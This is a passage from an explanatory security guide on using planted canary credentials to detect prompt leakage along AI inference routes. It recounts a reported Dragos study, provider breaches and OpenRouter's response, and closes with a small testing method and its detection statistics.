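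## Testing the promises with planted credentials

The gate compares each prompt with the audience and storage time the company has recorded for a route. Most of those records come from contracts and documentation. If these are inaccurate, the gate can apply its rule correctly and still send data to someone the owner never approved. A company can't inspect a provider's machines, but it can send canary credentials along a route and watch for their use.

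### How one secret identifies one route

The company plants a unique secret, such as a key to an empty AWS account, in exactly one request. Nobody can guess a long random key, so anyone who tries to log in with it must have got it from that request or from the company's own copy.

The test request should be a single call in a new conversation, with retries and fallbacks turned off. If the company instead planted a canary in the .env file of the running example and ran an ordinary agent session, the scaffold would send the canary 37 times, and a fallback might send one copy to a different provider. An alert would then identify the session but not which route exposed the canary.

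Even then, an alert identifies the route but not the company. A customer can narrow the search by comparing routes that share some of their companies, for example by sending several canaries on each of three routes.

| Route | Does anyone use its canaries? |
|---|---|
| Directly to host H | Yes |
| Through router R to host H | Yes |
| Through router R to host J | No |

The most likely source is H or a company working for it. A leak at R wouldn't explain why someone used the canaries sent directly to H.

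A login with a planted key is stronger evidence of misuse than a visit to a planted link. Many programs open links automatically, for example to check them for malware, so a visit may be harmless. Security scanners sometimes test keys too, but what the visitor does after logging in usually shows whether the login was a scan or misuse.

### What Dragos sent

HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, led a test of this kind from July to November 2026, and Dragos published the results on November 19. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty AWS accounts. Hackaday (2026) reports that other canaries were server passwords and the names of private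 code repositories, and that the team sent each canary only once, to a single provider.

The researchers also traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model. They did this by studying nested error messages and seeing which machines fetched images, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. McDaniel's *Dragos Canary Study* (2026) reports that several hundred of the routes passed through a system the researchers couldn't identify. One router forwarded requests to a marketplace it hadn't disclosed, and one seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A customer using these routes could not have used the published terms to identify everyone who received their prompts.

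### Attackers inside three hosting companies

Dragos found signs that attackers had stolen data from at least three hosting companies, which run models for other firms' customers. The earliest breach was in mid-July. None of the three knew about the thefts until Dragos told them.

In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, they checked for access to stored files and secrets, tried to activate models on Amazon Bedrock, and added their own users to keep their access. Constantin says only that they tried to add users. The planted keys were used in tens of thousands of AWS calls altogether, which is hard to explain as a routine security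 scan.

The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model. Moore infers from this that the attackers copied the data where it entered the host's systems. Dragos is also almost certain that they copied real customers' requests, because the host processed those alongside the bait. Both inferences are reasonable, but the canaries are direct evidence only of what happened to Dragos's own secrets.

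At the other two hosts, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). An attacker inside a host can copy a request while the host is still processing it, so this doesn't prove that either host broke a ZDR promise.

### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

Other leaks happened without a break-in. In the marketplace that Dragos studied, each request goes to the reseller with the lowest price, and any reseller who turns on request logging can read and keep the prompts. The researchers sent otherwise identical requests for the same model through different resellers, then recorded which routes led to someone using the planted credentials.

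The sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, who tried to log in to its test servers one attempt at a time. Dragos hasn't named the marketplace or said that it belongs to OpenRouter, the commercial router mentioned earlier. The finding agrees with the earlier study of 428 routers, in which someone used keys sent through some of the free ones. Neither study measures how common this is among resellers in general.

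### Two-thirds of which requests?

The third kind of finding concerns privacy settings that a provider apparently didn't honour. From July through October, Dragos sent requests marked either "no data collection" or ZDR to a Chinese AI laboratory's models, and reported that the laboratory's systems had fetched the planted links from about two-thirds of them. McDaniel, whose company sells tools for detecting secrets, gives the figure as two-thirds of prompts flagged ZDR, which leaves out the "no data collection" setting.

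The figure therefore does not mean that two-thirds of all ZDR requests, or of the nearly two million prompts, leaked. Among all the requests Dragos sent to the laboratory's models in those months, with or without a privacy setting, the share was more than half, so the settings evidently didn't stop the fetching.

Moore later identified the laboratory as MiniMax, according to *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters report in The Standard. He said someone repeatedly opened the links from an internet connection in Singapore, two to three days after the requests. This happened only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently. That comparison makes MiniMax's cloud a much more likely source than the router or the model.

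### What a fetched link proves

When a planted link is the only canary that anyone touches, the evidence for storage depends on how long after the prompt was sent someone opens the link. A scanner could open it immediately and keep nothing. If someone opens it two days later, some system must have kept the link that long, but it may have discarded the rest of the prompt. Neither observation shows whether anyone trained a model on the text.

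In an explanation published on November 24, MiniMax said its security system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR, stored the links in security logs, and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. Since a link is part of the prompt, MiniMax has acknowledged storing parts of ZDR requests, which the fetches alone could only suggest. It said it didn't keep full conversations, had deleted the stored links, and had turned the system off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed.

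This explanation fits the visits from Singapore, but other observations remain unexplained.

| What the researchers observed | What it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opened links from Singapore after two to three days | A system stored the links | Whether it stored anything else |
| A link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it | Someone or some program passed the link on | Who did so, and why |
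| Someone tried to download private code that MiniMax requests had mentioned | The repository names had left the requests | Who tried, and whether they got any code |
| Unusual activity from the Moscow region involved links sent to MiniMax | Information about the links may have spread further | Whether anyone in Russia opened them |

The Feishu link had gone through a US-based provider 24 days earlier, and three computers and three phones opened it within two minutes, according to The Sentinel's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access*. One innocent explanation is that MiniMax's security staff were discussing a suspicious link, but this is only a guess because MiniMax's statement did not address the chat or the attempted downloads. MiniMax said it had found no evidence, in the requests it checked, that conversations or responses had reached third parties.

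A customer may set a ZDR flag at a router, but the host behind the router may never have promised that customer zero data retention. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Moore's summary that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The customer's text was exposed whether or not the host broke a promise, but the customer would need to know who received the flag to decide whom to hold responsible.

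We can't calculate an industry-wide failure rate from the study, because "at least three" hosts is a count without a total to compare it with, and the two-thirds figure comes from one laboratory. Moore recommends buying directly from a large provider, which shortens the route prompts take, but Dragos also recorded large US providers fetching links after a request. Such a fetch could be a safety check, as MiniMax says its own were, so it is a reason to ask the provider for an explanation rather than accuse it.

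### How OpenRouter and the hosts responded

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (November 22, 2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's offering of a particular model. It withdrew eligibility from some endpoints because the researchers had flagged their providers, and from others as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

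OpenRouter also notified customers who might be affected and is adapting Dragos's method to run the tests continuously. It will require assurances and validation before restoring an endpoint's eligibility. In the flow rule's terms, the company had corrected the recorded storage time for 125 endpoints at once. A customer whose gate had copied the old entries would have kept sending ZDR-only data to those endpoints.

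By December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Its notice mentions Together AI, Phala and Novita only in a list of providers that have published security announcements, and Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* points out that nothing links their disclosures to the removals. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* nevertheless identify those three companies as the removed providers.

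The disclosures describe different failures.

| Company | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An outsider used a credential that a coding agent had exposed on GitHub to download stored samples of prompts | Some for MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server and obtained application credentials | Some for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 through OpenRouter, on October 21–22 and possibly until November 8 |
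| Novita | A routing mistake sent requests to MiniMax's own API | Some for MiniMax models, from May 28 to November 11 |
| Atlas Cloud | Someone opened links from prompts after Atlas Cloud forwarded them to MiniMax | Those for MiniMax M3, M2.7 and M3.1 Flash |

Storing nothing would have prevented the theft at Together AI, but it would not have prevented an attack like the one at Phala, on a server processing live requests. At Novita, the customer's list of who could read its prompts wrongly omitted MiniMax for more than five months. Atlas Cloud had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep customers' data out of China. It has now stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to the three models as exposed.

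### Running a small test

A company can use the same method on its own routes with far fewer prompts.

1. List each combination of address, account, model and privacy setting that the agent uses. If a router allows it, fix the host as well. On OpenRouter, the customer can set `provider.zdr` to true to restrict a request to ZDR endpoints, and the test should include requests with and without that setting.
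2. Create a unique link and a unique key for every test request. Thinkst's Canarytokens service provides free ones. The key's account should be empty and have no permissions or means of spending money.
3. Set up the controls. Trigger one canary from an outside machine to confirm that the alert works. Keep another group in the same records without ever sending them, and send a third group to a local model through the same scaffold. If someone uses a canary from either group, the leak is probably on the company's side.
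4. Send each canary once, on one route. Spread the requests over several weeks, and make them resemble the agent's real work, since a dishonest router may behave well at first or ignore obvious tests.
5. Record the canary, time, route, settings and full request in a place that no agent can read. For every alert, record the time, source address and attempted actions.
6. Wait at least 90 days before drawing a first conclusion, and leave the alerts on afterwards.
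7. If someone uses a canary, stop sending sensitive data on that route and revoke every real credential that has travelled on it. Keep the evidence, tell the owners of other data sent there, and ask each company on the route for an explanation. Then repeat the test with new canaries.

The limits on the account matter because thieves can run up large bills. In 2024, researchers at the security company Permiso leaked an AWS key on GitHub to see what attackers would do with it. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that attackers tried the key within minutes. About 40 days later, they used the account to run more than 75,000 prompts in two days.

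The 90-day wait is a compromise. Thieves tested some of Dragos's keys within hours, the Feishu link surfaced after 24 days, and someone opened other links months after the only request that contained them. A company can't wait out every possible delay before it starts work, but keeping the alerts active afterward takes little effort.

Canaries can also test the company's own gate. The company plants a key in a test project's .env file, labels it {C}, runs the agent, and searches the captured requests for the key. If the key appears in a request to a hosted model, the gate has failed, and the company learns this before anyone tries to use a stolen key. The search should include common encodings of the key, although it can't cover every way a program might disguise the key.

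### What 300 silent canaries mean

Suppose someone on a route is exposing every request, and each exposed request has a probability *p* of triggering its canary. If the canaries behave independently, the chance that *n* of them produce at least one alert is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance that the canaries would have revealed such a leak, if it existed, is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95.1%. That chance depends heavily on *p*, which the company doesn't know.

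| Chance that an exposed request triggers its canary | Canaries needed for at least 95% detection | Chance of detection with 300 canaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 3 | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 29 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25.9% |
| 0% | No number is enough | 0% |

A small test can therefore catch a system that opens most links, as MiniMax's did, but it is poor at finding a thief who rarely tries the keys. Even Dragos's prompts would have come to only about 1,000 per route if the team had divided them equally among the 2,000 routes. At *p* = 0.1%, the team would then have missed a leak on any given route about 37% of the time.

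The same table applies if only some requests leak. If an attacker copies a tenth of the traffic and tests 1% of the stolen keys, each canary has a 0.1% chance of producing an alert, and the detection rate with 300 canaries falls to about 26%.

Assuming that the canaries are independent is also optimistic. The attackers in the largest breach took everything during short windows, so 300 canaries sent on one afternoon could all have fallen outside them. Thieves may treat a whole batch the same way. If there is a 40% chance that they never test AWS keys, no number of AWS canaries can raise the detection rate above 60%. Using several kinds of canary and sending them on different days reduces both problems.

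A 95% detection rate also doesn't mean the route is 95% likely to be safe. Suppose the company initially thought there was a 10% chance of a leak with *p* = 1% and a 90% chance of no leak. After 300 silent canaries, the chance of a leak falls to about 0.5%. If *p* were 0.01%, the same result would lower it only to 9.7%.

### Why silence can't prove deletion

A canary triggers an alert only if someone uses it. Canaries therefore can't distinguish a provider that stores a prompt for two years without using the key from one that deletes the prompt immediately. When a provider stores the prompt but never uses the key, *p* is zero, and the formula gives a detection rate of zero for any number of canaries.

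The canary also triggers no alert if an employee reads the prompt but doesn't use the key, if a thief wants only the source code beside it, or if a company trains a model on the text. The first alert may also come long after the company approved the route, for example if the provider kept a prompt from July and an attacker stole it the following spring.
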